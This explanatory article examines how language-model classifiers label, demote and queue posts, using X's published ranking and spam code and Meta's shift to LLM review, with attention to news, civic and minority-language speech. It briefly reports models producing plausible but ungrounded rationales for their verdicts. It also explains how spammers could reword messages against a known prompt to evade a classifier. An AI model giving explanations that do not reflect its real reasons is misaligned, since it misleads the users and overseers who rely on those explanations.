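# Language-model classifiers as gatekeepers of news, civic content and minority-language speech

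## Background: how a risk label decides who sees a post

Content moderation means checking posts on an online platform against its rules and acting on those that break them. Large platforms receive far more posts than people could read, so software checks them first. It gives a post a risk label, which is a tag or score meaning that the post may be harmful, spam, sensitive or against the rules. Platforms use these labels to remove posts, to show them to fewer people, and to choose which ones human reviewers see and in what order. In recent years, more and more of these labels have come from large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots.

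Classification errors affect some kinds of speech more than others. A classifier can mislabel a news report that quotes a threat as a threat itself, and can do the same to an angry post about an election or a joke in a dialect that is rare in the training data. Critics describe the resulting systems as editors whom nobody can hold to account. Defenders reply that language models can apply written rules more accurately than older tools, adapt faster when the rules change, and spare poorly paid workers from seeing abuse and gore every day. Both positions depend on how a label is produced and what a platform then does with it.

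### Classifiers, scores and thresholds

A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes. In moderation there are usually two, violating and acceptable. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta's AI division, describes the standard form. The model receives an instruction, a policy and a post, and returns a score, which is its estimate of the probability that the post violates the policy. The platform picks a threshold and treats every post that scores at or above it as a violation. With a threshold of 0.80, for example, a post scoring 0.81 is treated as a violation and one scoring 0.79 is not.

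Engineers set the threshold using posts whose correct labels they already know. They may aim for a certain precision (the share of flagged posts that really are violations), a certain recall (the share of violations that the classifier catches), or the least total harm from mistakes. The sample prompt in Liu and colleagues' paper also has fields for the account's name, biography, stated country and follower count, so a score can depend on who is posting as well as the words.

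A base model is the general-purpose language model underneath such a classifier. A company can prompt it to act as a moderator, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to say whether a text breaks a list of safety rules. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) described an early and much-copied one. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 on part of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and chatbot responses, going through the training examples about once. The resulting model begins its answer with the word "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability it gives to that first word serves as the score. Llama Guard was built to screen conversations with chatbots, but the same method works for any text. The fine-tuning is light, so most of what the guard model has learned about language,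 including which phrases tend to go with danger, comes from Llama 2.

Scores are harder to use when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Such a model has already written its conclusion by the time it gives its verdict, and Liu and colleagues found that the scores bunch near 0 and 1. When nearly every post scores at one of these extremes, moving the threshold makes little difference. Their remedy is to run the model several times on the same post and average the results.

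### From word lists to written policies

Automated moderation began with keyword filters and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of known prohibited files. Small alterations to the content defeated both (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025, *Policy-as-Prompt*). Machine-learning classifiers followed around 2016, according to Bernard (2025) in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*. They could detect variations on a harmful phrase, and later versions also took the surrounding words into account.

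The best-known public tool of that generation is Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit. A publisher or researcher sends it a comment and gets back a toxicity score. Many academic studies have used that score to measure online abuse. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service stops after December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to a replacement. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

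Perspective and its contemporaries learned from labelled examples. A policy team writes guidelines, annotators apply them to thousands of posts, and training adjusts the classifier's settings until its output matches their labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that the classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer the rules from the examples. Changing a rule therefore requires new labels and new training. Liu and colleagues report that a trained group of expert reviewers at Meta produces a few hundred labels a week, and that getting from a few hundred good labels to a few thousand usually takes months.

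Policy-as-prompt skips that step. The moderator gives a language model the written rules and the post, and asks for a verdict. Changing a rule means editing the text. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models for this purpose that anyone may download and modify. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform them, and that they are too slow and costly to run on everything, so it uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that deserves a closer look. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) finds the same division of labour across the industry, with language models handling sarcasm, cultural references and other grey areas. A post that the small classifiers do not flag may therefore never reach a language model.

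The wording of written instructions can affect a classifier's verdicts in ways that no policy team intends. Palla and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on 2,115 requests that users had typed into a music service's playlist generator. They rewrote the policy in several styles while keeping its meaning. A version with altered punctuation scored 78.90% accuracy and a concise version 78.97%, a difference well within chance, but the two prompts gave different verdicts on some of the same requests. *Case as Judge* (2026) reports the same weakness and proposes storing past decisions as precedents, so that a policy change means relabelling the precedents.

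Rewording a prompt will probably leave a platform's overall figures about where they were, but even a comma in a prompt the poster has never read may decide whether a particular post is flagged. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a comparison of moderation models on seven public test sets, reworded the instruction for four models on three of the sets. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model kept its general tendency to flag too much or too little. Swapping the order of the two answer options had a larger effect, reversing that tendency in four combinations.

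### One post through the pipeline

Suppose a small-town newspaper posts a report of a council meeting. A man in the audience told the councillors he would burn the building down, and police arrested him. The headline quotes his words. The platform's rules forbid threats but allow reporting on them. The scores and thresholds that follow are invented, but the stages are typical.

The first stage is labelling. A fast classifier flags the quoted words and passes the post to a language model, which scores it 0.62 for violent threats. The model has mistaken mentioning a phrase for using it, which is a known failing. Bernard describes tests, presented by Kristina Gligoric of Johns Hopkins University in September 2025, in which language models, including the newest commercial ones, failed to distinguish counterspeech from the speech it was answering in at least 15 to 20% of cases. Having the models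 reason step by step substantially reduced the error rate. The tests covered counterspeech rather than news, and models have improved since, so the figure is at best a rough guide to how often models mislabel a news report like this one.

The platform then filters posts by score. According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), the system may remove a post when it is nearly certain of a violation, and sends the post to human reviewers when it is less certain. Suppose this platform removes posts that score 0.95 or higher, and demotes those between 0.50 and 0.95 and queues them for review. The council report's score falls in the second range, so the post is demoted and queued.

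Demotion means showing a post to fewer people, or lower in a feed, without removing it. Authors can see when a post has been removed, but a demoted post looks the same as before on the newspaper's page. If it draws 300 readers when similar reports usually draw 3,000, the editor can't tell whether the cause was a risk label or a slow news day.

The third stage is ranking. A feed scores each candidate post for each reader and shows the highest-scoring posts first. The council report would have scored 4.0 for a typical local reader, putting it at the top of the feed. The platform halves the scores of demoted posts, so the report now scores 2.0. If thirty other posts score 2.5, the report drops from first place to thirty-first, and a reader who stops after twenty posts never sees it. In a feed with less competition, where the next-best post scored 1.5, the same penalty would have left the report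 in first place. The effect of a demotion therefore depends on the scores of competing posts as well as the size of the penalty.

The last stage is the review queue, where a person might correct the mistake. Platforms rank queued posts by priority rather than order of arrival. In a statement updated in November 2024, Meta lists three factors that set its order: how severe the potential harm is, how fast the post is spreading, and how likely it is to break the rules. The simplest way to combine such factors is to multiply them.

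| Post | Probability of violation | Severity (1 to 5) | Expected views | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prank video, going viral | 0.15 | 3 | 900,000 | 405,000 |
| Insults aimed at a footballer | 0.50 | 2 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Council report | 0.62 | 4 | 800 | 1,984 |

The council report comes last in the queue, although it has the highest probability and the highest severity. If the reviewers get through 500 posts a day, and more than 500 new posts a day score above 1,984, nobody will ever review it. Once the platform demotes the report, its expected views may fall to 400 and its priority to 992, which makes it even less likely that a reviewer will see the report and reverse the demotion.

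Real systems vary the formula. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Meta and two universities, lists three ordering rules in use. One ranks posts by probability of violation alone, which would put the council report first. Another multiplies that probability by the post's views in the most recent period, and the third multiplies it by the views still to come. None of the three includes severity. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes a measure that multiplies severity by predicted views plus a constant, which gives even an obscure post some weight.

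Counting views makes sense because reviewers are scarce and a threat seen by a million people can do more damage than one seen by eight hundred. Gocmen and colleagues define the goal as minimising the views that posts collect before review, weighted by the probability that each post breaks the rules. Their improved rule caps the number of future views that can count, and in simulations it saved 11 to 20% of reviewers' hours for the same protection. But the goal doesn't account for acceptable posts that are demoted while they wait, so it includes no penalty for the council report's delay, however long that lasts.

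The formula can also take account of a post's subject. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), which describes Facebook's queue simulator, gives an example in which a post's predicted views are multiplied by a weight if classifiers judge it likely to concern civic matters, health or COVID-19. With a weight of 4 and a 90% probability that the council report is civic, its priority would be 3.6 times as high. If the report had been wrongly demoted, a person would see it sooner. The weighting also means that people review political posts more often than other posts with the same reach.

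Makhijani and colleagues also show how a whole queue can stall. Facebook divided its queues by attributes such as language, market and type of violation, and reviewers could work only on those they had the skills for. If a queue's reviewers can also serve a higher-priority queue, the lower-priority one may go unreviewed. A platform can prevent this by reserving a fixed share of reviewers' time for the lower-priority queue. Waiting times also climb steeply as reviewers' spare time runs out, and a small language with a handful of reviewers has little to spare. In one of the paper's examples, raising reviewers' workload from 96.4% to 99.6% of the available hours lengthened the average wait from 189 seconds to 1,343.

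### The arithmetic of mistakes

How often a post like the council report gets a wrong label depends heavily on how rare real violations are. Suppose 1% of 1,000,000 posts break the rules, and the classifier catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the acceptable posts. A second group of 50,000 posts is in a dialect that the classifier handles less well. Violations are just as rare in this group and the classifier catches the same share of them, but it wrongly flags 6% of the acceptable posts.

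| | Main group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Violations | 10,000 | 500 |
| Violations caught | 9,000 | 450 |
| Acceptable posts flagged (false positives) | 19,800 | 2,970 |
| Precision | 31% | 13% |

In the main group, the classifier labels 98% of posts correctly, yet more than two-thirds of its flags are wrong. Acceptable posts outnumber violations by 99 to 1, so a small error rate on acceptable posts produces more flags than a high detection rate on violations. In the second group, 87% of flags are wrong. A platform that published only a combined figure would report a precision of 29%, which would hide how much worse the classifier performs on the second group.

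Hu's results suggest that many models do worse than these rates, at least on hard material. Among the general-purpose models, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of benign items, while OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% but missed 54% of the harmful ones. GPT-4.1-mini had the lowest false-positive rate in Hu's main results table, 5.7%, but missed a quarter of the harmful items. The guard models raised fewer false alarms on average than the general-purpose models, though ShieldGemma, which covers only four kinds of harm, missed half of the harmful items. Hu's error rates do not carry over directly to a live platform, because some of the test sets consist of items chosen to provoke mistakes, half of all items are harmful, and the models ranked are small. The variation between models does carry over, since two models given the same instructions and texts can err in opposite directions.

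A platform can change the balance between missed violations and wrong flags by moving the model's threshold. Suppose it raises the threshold for the million posts, so that the classifier catches 70% of violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of acceptable posts. It makes 7,000 correct flags and 4,950 wrong ones, and precision rises to 59%. The change spares 14,850 acceptable posts but lets through 2,000 more violations, about one for every seven posts spared.

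Whether that is a good trade depends on a judgment about how many false alarms one miss is worth. Hu uses that number as a weight in calculating a classifier's total error, which is the false-positive rate times the share of acceptable posts, plus the miss rate times the share of harmful posts times the weight. In the example, the higher threshold is better if the weight is below about 7.4, and the lower threshold is better if it is above. Most people would set the weight far higher than that for a credible threat to kill, and probably far lower for a rude remark about a mayor. Hu found that when harmful content makes up 5% of the total or less, OLMo-2-7B can have the lowest weighted error of the models, even though it misses more than half of the harmful content. Better classifiers reduce both kinds of error, but somebody still has to choose the weight, and a platform that picks a threshold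 without discussing the weight chooses one implicitly.

A threshold can also be misleading. Hu found that all six general-purpose models were overconfident, meaning they were right less often than their scores implied. Rescaling the scores by a single constant, a standard correction, cut the gap between scores and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Without this correction, a rule to remove posts only at 0.95 or above may be wrong much more often than the threshold implies.

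### Gatekeepers and what they answer for

Journalism scholars call whoever stands at such a point a "gatekeeper". The psychologist Kurt Lewin observed that news travels through channels with gates, each governed by either impartial rules or a gatekeeper. *The "Gatekeeper"* (White, 1964; first published in 1950) applied the idea to a wire editor on a Midwestern morning paper, whom it called Mr. Gates. For one week in February 1949, the editor kept every agency story he turned down. He had received about 12,400 column inches and printed 1,297, roughly a tenth. At the end of each night, he spent up to two hours writing his reasons on the rejected copy, including "He's too Red" and "Never use this". White concluded that the selection of news was highly subjective.

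Reese and Ballinger (2001), in *The Roots of a Sociology of News*, thought that White had overstated the importance of Mr. Gates. Of the 910 reasons Mr. Gates gave when choosing between reports of the same event, 640 concerned lack of space. Later analysis also showed that the mix of subjects he printed largely followed the mix the agencies had sent him, so much of the selection had happened before the reports reached him. The same caution applies to the algorithms that rank news and social feeds, which scholars have since included in the idea of gatekeeping. A platform that builds its classifier on another company's base model is in roughly the same position as Mr. Gates, making the last of several selections.

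A risk label has features of both sides of Lewin's distinction between impartial rules and gatekeepers. A written policy that a machine applies to every post looks like an impartial rule. It looks more like a gatekeeper when the outcome depends on a threshold someone chose, the wording of a prompt and the biases of a base model.

Newspaper editors can be held to account for their decisions. In most countries the paper is liable in court if it prints a libel, readers can complain and demand corrections, and the publisher can dismiss the editor. Colleagues also keep watch. White told Reese and Ballinger that, while working on a copy desk, he had trimmed a columnist whose politics he disliked, until the managing editor noticed that the columns were getting shorter and called him in to explain. None of this gives rights to the people whose work the editor leaves out. The agency reporters whose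 stories Mr. Gates rejected received no notice or reasons and could not appeal. His notes exist only because a researcher asked for them. It would be unfair to hold a classifier to a standard that no newsroom ever met, although a story that one paper rejected might still run in another, and a large platform may have no rival of comparable reach.

"Unaccountable" therefore needs a definition that a system could pass or fail. Four tests supply one:

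1. Is the author told that the platform has removed or limited the post?
2. Does the author get reasons specific enough to argue with?
3. Can the author challenge the decision before someone with the power to reverse it?
4. Is an identifiable person or body answerable for the decision, and for the pattern of decisions it belongs to?

A system can pass some of these tests and fail others. Mr. Gates would have failed the first three and passed the fourth. A platform that removes a post, sends a form notice and offers an appeal button passes the first test and perhaps the third, but its notice may be too vague to pass the second. With demotion, the first test is the hardest to pass, and the others depend on it, since an author who does not know of a decision cannot ask for reasons or contest it. In the council report's case, the system fails the first test, so the newspaper can do neither.

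Language models bear most on the second and fourth tests, with conflicting effects. A model that works from a written policy can explain every verdict, which a keyword filter never could, but its explanation may not be the actual cause of the verdict. Liu and colleagues found that some training methods led models to write plausible rationales that fitted the expected label but were not grounded in the post or the policy. On who is answerable, Palla and colleagues point out that a bad decision may come from the policy's wording, the model's handling of that wording, or both, and that the policy writers, the prompt engineers and the model's supplier all contributed to it. They recommend keeping a running record of every change to a prompt and the reason for it. A platform with such a record could at least find out which edit had moved a town's council report to thirty-first place.

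## What platforms disclose about their own classifiers

An editor whose council report has dropped to thirty-first place depends on the platform to explain why. In 2026, X (formerly Twitter) published much of the code that ranks posts and limits their reach. The same year, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that language models would take over work from its human reviewers, and gave some test results. Code is better evidence than an announcement of how a system works, because it contains rules that an announcement would leave out, but it shows very little about how often the system is wrong.

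### X's releases of January, May and August

X first published part of its feed algorithm in 2023. According to Social Media Today, that listing was incomplete and X never updated it, despite promises from its owner, Elon Musk. PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* reports that on January 20, 2026, X released new code for its For You feed, which mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from other accounts. X added to that code on May 15 and August 13.

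xAI, which makes the Grok language models, publishes X's code with a guide, *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026). The guide explains how a model named Phoenix ranks posts. Phoenix uses what a reader has liked, replied to and shared to estimate how likely that reader is to take each of fifteen actions in response to a new post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Likes, replies and reposts raise the total, while blocks, mutes and reports lower it.

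In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1, a reply 5 and a report −50. A post with an 8% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report scores 0.08 + 0.10 − 0.05, or 0.13. If Phoenix instead predicts a 0.4% chance of a report, the score falls to −0.02. An article about policing can therefore rank lower in the feed of a reader who is likely to object to it, even though no classifier has labelled it risky.

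X calls Phoenix "Grok-based". xAI says its engineers adapted for recommendation the code of an early Grok release's transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models), and that the model learns what is relevant from records of users' behaviour. "Grok-based" therefore seems to describe Phoenix's design and does not appear to mean that Grok's opinions decide what people see. xAI does not specify whether the production model also starts from Grok's trained weights.

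If a language model's values enter X's feed, the more likely route is Grox, a separate service that X added to the published code in May. Its classifiers examine the posts themselves to detect spam, sort posts into categories and enforce X's policies, among other tasks. After Phoenix picks the highest-scoring posts, a visibility filter uses their labels to drop any that are spam, violent or gory.

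The August release covered this last stage. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, X described it as "the code that affects a post's visibility in the For You timeline". Alongside it, X released Under the Hood, a tool that lets users look up labels on their own posts.

### How a reply can score zero

*Demoted, but not labelled*, by Clayton Bax (writing as onyxdigital), traces in detail the part of the August code that looks for spam in replies. It is one person's reading of the August 13 version, and xAI had updated the repository again by September 10. Most people who take part in political arguments on X do so in replies, and the code shows how a model's classification reduces reach.

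One check looks for coordinated spam in replies. Before any model runs, a filter skips threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers and threads less than two levels deep. It also skips replies from accounts with a high reputation score or a grey badge, which X gives to governments and multilateral organisations. The follower rule is named "low blast radius" in the code, meaning that spam in a small thread reaches few people. Bax finds this defensible as engineering, since computing power is limited. However, the rule makes protection from spam depend on the follower count of whoever started the thread, and he found it only in a source file.

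The program numbers the posts in a thread that passes the filter and gives them to a language model, which returns the numbers of those it classifies as spam. The program then applies three fixed rules. It discards the whole result if the newest reply is not among the flagged posts, if the person who started the thread has already answered that reply's author, or if the model flagged only one post. This check alone therefore can't catch a single spam post in a thread, or spam from someone the original poster has already answered.

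xAI's guide claims to have eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", which seems hard to square with three hand-written checks. The guide's notes on design apply the claim to judging relevance, which is Phoenix's job, so the two are compatible. But someone who read only the guide would not learn that fixed rules can overrule the model on spam.

Replies go through a different check when the person who started the thread or the person being answered has more than 15,000 followers. A small version of Grok 4 rates each reply from 0 to 3, and a reply rated 0 fails.

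When a reply fails either check, the program calls a function that can attach a risk label named RiskyHighVizReply, then gives the reply a ranking score of zero. The function doesn't attach the label if the reply's author has a grey badge or a high reputation score, but the reply still gets a score of zero.

Suppose a nurse and a health ministry both reply to a senator who has 200,000 followers, and Grok rates both replies 0. Only the nurse's reply also gets a label, because important accounts are exempt from labels. Bax infers that Under the Hood draws on the store of labels, which is separate from the store of ranking scores. If so, only the nurse can find a trace of what happened, and the exemption leaves important accounts less able than ordinary users to discover a demotion.

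The exemption probably matters less in the coordinated-spam check, where the filter keeps most replies from such accounts away from the model. An exempt author further up a thread can still get an unlabelled zero, though. Bax found no such filter in the busy-thread check. Large newsrooms and well-known reporters could plausibly have high reputation scores, and they often reply in busy threads. Nobody outside X knows how often the gap affects them. The program counts every label it skips for this reason, so X could publish the number.

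Bax also found that when the program stores the model's reasoning, it keeps only the last 500 characters. A user given that text as an explanation might well get one that starts mid-sentence. Even the full text might be one of the ungrounded rationales that Liu and colleagues described.

The label's design allows it to apply only in certain countries or only when certain accounts view the post. A label can also expire or be part of an experiment. Bax could not establish whether X uses these options for replies. Where a platform uses them, an editor who checks a post from the office may see it displayed normally while readers elsewhere cannot see it.

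### What X withheld, and its reason

The August release leaves out some of the parts that matter most to authors. The table combines Bax's findings with *What's missing*, an anonymous reader's inventory of the same release.

| Part of the system | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix (ranking) | The scoring formula and its weights, a small model that outsiders can run | The trained model that X uses in production, the way X compiles a reader's history |
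| Grox (labelling) | The sequence of steps, the follower limits, the fixed checks | The main prompts |
| Visibility filter | The order of the filters, the families of safety rules | Some rule files, and several severity cutoffs, which X replaced with 9.99 |

An outsider can use this material to follow a post from stage to stage, but can't predict the verdict on it because the prompts and cutoffs are missing. The prompts contain the working version of the rules, and the cutoffs are the thresholds for acting on them. Anyone who fed the council report into the published code would find where a model judges it, but not the instructions the model receives. The small, two-layer Phoenix model lets a researcher check that the pipeline runs, but its rankings need not resemble those of the live system.

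X gives its reason in a code comment: "prompts are excluded to reduce gameability of the system." For spam, the worry is reasonable. A spammer who had the prompt could run it on a similar model and reword a message until it passed, without putting an account at risk. Without the prompt, the spammer has to post each version to test it. Knowing the cutoff would also help, because the spammer could stop rewording once the score fell below it.

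X has not applied this reasoning consistently. The release reveals that the coordinated-spam check ignores threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers, which is arguably more useful to spammers than the wording of a prompt. It also contains some of the instructions the model receives with the thread, including one never to flag the post that started it. xAI also publishes the prompts for its Grok chatbot and for the Grok account that answers questions on X, although people try to manipulate chatbots too. The stakes there are different, because tricking a chatbot does not usually expose a large audience to a scam.

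The argument for secrecy is weaker for rules on violence or abuse than for rules on spam. A user who rewords a post until it obeys a published rule has, in most cases, done what the rule asks. Some people would use the published rule to disguise threats in code, so a platform might still withhold the passages that list coded terms. Spammers have even less to gain from seeing how the system sorts posts by topic. The argument does not apply to statistics, since a spammer learns nothing useful from the share of news posts that a classifier wrongly flags or the number of labels X skipped for government accounts.

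Platforms also have options between secrecy and full publication, such as letting outside auditors test the prompts under a duty of confidence. Bax looked for a breach of EU law and concluded that the law does not require platforms to publish prompts. X is therefore free to withhold them, but concern about "gameability" explains only part of what it has withheld.

### Under the Hood

X's lookup tool is meant to show authors demotions they otherwise couldn't see. When it launched in August, it was open to a random group of accounts that were at least a year old and had posted at least ten times in the previous month. Roboin Blog's *I tried X’s official shadowban checker, “Under the hood”* (2026) describes what one such user received. ("Shadowban" is a popular term for a restriction hidden from the author, and X avoids it.) The user got a data file for July, generated by X on August 8. Of the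 user's 383 posts, two had been labeled SPAM_HIGH_RECALL, and the stated effect was that X didn't recommend them to people who did not follow the account.

The name of that label suggests a classifier set to catch as much spam as possible, probably with more false positives as a result. X says only that the post "may contain spam". The penalty would do little harm to someone posting for friends, but recommendations to non-followers may be the main reason a small newspaper seeking new readers is on the platform.

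The file didn't identify the two posts. The blogger, who had earlier built a tool for detecting shadowbans, called the release a major step forward but thought the omission limited its usefulness. An author who knows only that two of 383 posts were labelled can't check them against the rules, or argue that one quoted a threat in order to report it.

X has since disclosed some of the missing information. In September it began showing whether a legal demand had limited an account or post, including the country where X had withheld a post (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares more insight into penalties impacting post reach*). Another update, around the end of October, lets users identify which posts received a label limiting their visibility, according to popculturenews' *X now lets users see which posts were shadowbanned* (2026).

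With that update, X comes close to passing the first of the four tests of accountability, whether the author is told, but the author still has to look for the label. Monthly figures also arrive late for journalism, since few people are still reading a July story when its label appears in August. The only reason the August file gave for a label was a one-line description, the same for every post that received it. If Bax is right about where the data comes from, a reply with a zero score and no label would still not show up. Even so, the tool gives a newspaper on X something to check when its readership drops.

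### Meta's move to language-model review

In May 2025, Meta wrote that large language models were "operating beyond that of human performance for select policy areas" (WYSU, 2025). On March 19, 2026, it promised "more advanced AI systems" over the next few years and less reliance on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) confirmed that these tools are built on large language models.

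Meta reported that in early tests the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. It said they also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught before, and helped cut user reports about the most-impersonated celebrities by more than 80%. These impressive figures come from areas where it is fairly clear what counts as a violation, since a fake shop or a stolen identity is wrong whoever posts it. Meta gave no results for threats, hate speech or graphic violence, where the same words or pictures may be a violation in one post and journalism in another.

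Meta also said in the announcement that its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier ones covered around 80 languages. This could help speakers of small languages more than any other change, because their posts would no longer have to wait for one of a few reviewers. But coverage means only that the systems can process a language, and Meta published no accuracy figures for individual languages with the announcement.

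In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), published the same day, Meta said it would move to AI-first enforcement only when the technology had consistently done better than existing systems "in all of our tests". People would continue to write the policies, train and check the models, and make the most complex decisions. Meta's examples of such decisions were reports to law enforcement and the final say on appeals against disabled accounts. They did not include appeals about single posts, the kind a newspaper is most likely to bring.

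The shift to language models came sooner than "the next few years" suggested. In June the *Financial Times* reported that they had already taken over about half of the requests that would have gone to Meta's human reviewers. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarises the report, including that Meta expected to save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputed that cost was the motive and cited quality instead.

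The half is a share of the review requests that used to wait for a person, not of all moderation decisions, many of which software already made alone. Meta also planned to automate more than 90% of review for some types of content by the end of 2026. The headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, applies that figure to staff instead of review work. The report did describe layoffs, mainly among contractors.

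The change could make the error on the council report more or less likely to be corrected. A person might never have reached the report in the review queue, while a model can review it within seconds and might detect that the threat is in quotation marks. But human review was valuable partly because people tend to make different mistakes from software. If the reviewing model shares a base model with the one that first flagged the post, it is more likely to repeat the error than to correct it.

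Meta has also changed its base model. According to The Decoder, it had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and support, then told staff to switch to its own new model, Muse Spark. Users found out through the press. If classifiers inherit values from their base models, the switch could change which posts fail, even though Meta's written rules stayed the same. X may also use a Google model. Its coordinated-spam check refers to a model by a name from Gemma, Google's family of freely available models, though Bax had not read the file that would confirm which model it is. If the name is accurate, two rival platforms relied for a time on the same supplier for some of their judgements, which is how a model monoculture would begin.

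### The dispute over accuracy

Meta's main evidence for the new systems is its statement to the *Financial Times* that, on average, its models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. It gave the *Guardian* the same figures in November and described them as the results of its "latest tests".

Meta says that in these tests it compares the systems' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, so a "mistake" is presumably a departure from what those reviewers would have decided. This is a sensible way to check whether a model applies Meta's rules as Meta intends, but it is less useful for finding the reviewers' own errors. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* adds that Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If reviewers have habitually misread a joke in some dialect as an insult,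 a model can learn the misreading in training and then score well for repeating it in the test.

A lower error rate may not reduce the number of errors. If reviewers wrongly penalised 10 of every 100 posts they acted on, a 13% improvement would bring that down to 8.7. If the system then acted on about 15% more posts, the total number of wrong penalties would be the same as before. Language models make it easier to check more posts, and Meta lists extra capacity among their advantages.

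Staff have given a less favourable account. In June, insiders told the *Financial Times* that the models still removed or hid harmless posts, and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises further accounts, which the *Guardian* published on November 25. Employees told the newspaper that the systems handled nuance poorly, particularly in languages other than English, and often took down posts that should have stayed up. They described "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff, and said that it had become harder for users to get a mistake corrected. One had tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

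Meta rejected this account, citing its average test results and users' ability to appeal. It called claims of enforcement based on political affiliation or advocacy "baseless".

Both accounts can be true. Anonymous employees can't supply an error rate, and people whose colleagues are losing their jobs to a system have reason to dwell on its failures. But they do see the cases it gets wrong, and an average improvement of 13% is consistent with many such errors. It is also consistent with their complaint about other languages, which Meta's answer did not address.

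Meta has also had trouble with fraud detection, where it reported some of its best results. eDiscovery Today's *Meta's Automated AI Moderation Systems Are the Latest to Go Rogue* (2026) describes Instagram users who lost their accounts over supposed fraud. Meta's staff had to restore the accounts by hand, and several users got a quick answer only after they contacted the *New York Times*.

Meta's explanations of individual errors have also sometimes changed. On October 17, 2026, it suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. A Meta vice-president first blamed unusually high rates of posting and sharing, then said the next day that security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*). The second explanation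 may simply be a correction, but No Kings had the wrong one for a day, and an organisation needs to know which rule it is supposed to have broken to contest a decision.

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, took a position between the company and its critics soon after the March announcement. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), the Board's four co-chairs saw large potential benefits. If the new systems worked as promised, the co-chairs expected them to remove less speech by mistake and give users better explanations. The systems could also spare reviewers some of the worst material and improve moderation in languages with few resources.

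The co-chairs had reservations about how language models handle sarcasm, humour and coded language, and about their built-in bias and tendency to make things up. They doubted that safeguards could always keep pace with a sudden crisis. They were uneasy about language models "effectively deciding what speech should stay on platforms" without human rights necessarily at the core of those decisions. They asked for independent oversight and regular audits of actual performance, and urged Meta to publish its test results so that outsiders could see how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. The Oversight Board's earlier paper, *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, argued that users should be told whether a person or a machine took down their post, and be able to explain its context when they appeal.

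A demand for figures comparing Meta's models with people in each language is more useful than a general call for transparency, because those figures would settle much of the argument between Meta and its staff. If the models do better than people in Amharic or Burmese as well as in English, Meta could show it in a table.

### Error rates by topic, language and outlet

Meta publishes one error figure for its whole operation. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That share is small, but people post hundreds of billions of items. For the third quarter of 2025, Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* gives counts of at least 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or more than half a million a day in total. Precision was above 90% on Facebook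 and above 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was a mistake.

Those figures predate most of the move to language models, and they count only removals, so they leave out posts that the system wrongly demoted. They are also not broken down by subject or language. Meta has in the past ranked civic content differently from other posts, which shows that it can identify such posts at scale, but the global figure does not separate them out.

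A combined figure can improve while the results for one group get worse. Suppose human reviewers made 10,000 mistakes in some period, 9,000 in widely spoken languages and 1,000 in small ones, and language models then took over the reviewing.

| | Mistakes by reviewers | Mistakes by models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely spoken languages | 9,000 | 7,200 | −20% |
| Small languages | 1,000 | 1,500 | +50% |
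| Total | 10,000 | 8,700 | −13% |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, Meta could truthfully announce 13% fewer mistakes even if its employees were right to complain that things had got much worse for speakers of small languages. The real split could just as well favour those speakers, because the published average is compatible with both. The average also doesn't show how mistakes differ between news and other posts, or between one newspaper and another.

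X's code has the opposite limitation, in that it shows where the system would record detections, skipped labels and malformed answers from the model, but not the totals, which are on X's servers. Even complete code could not provide an error rate, because someone has to check a sample of labelled posts to decide which labels were wrong.

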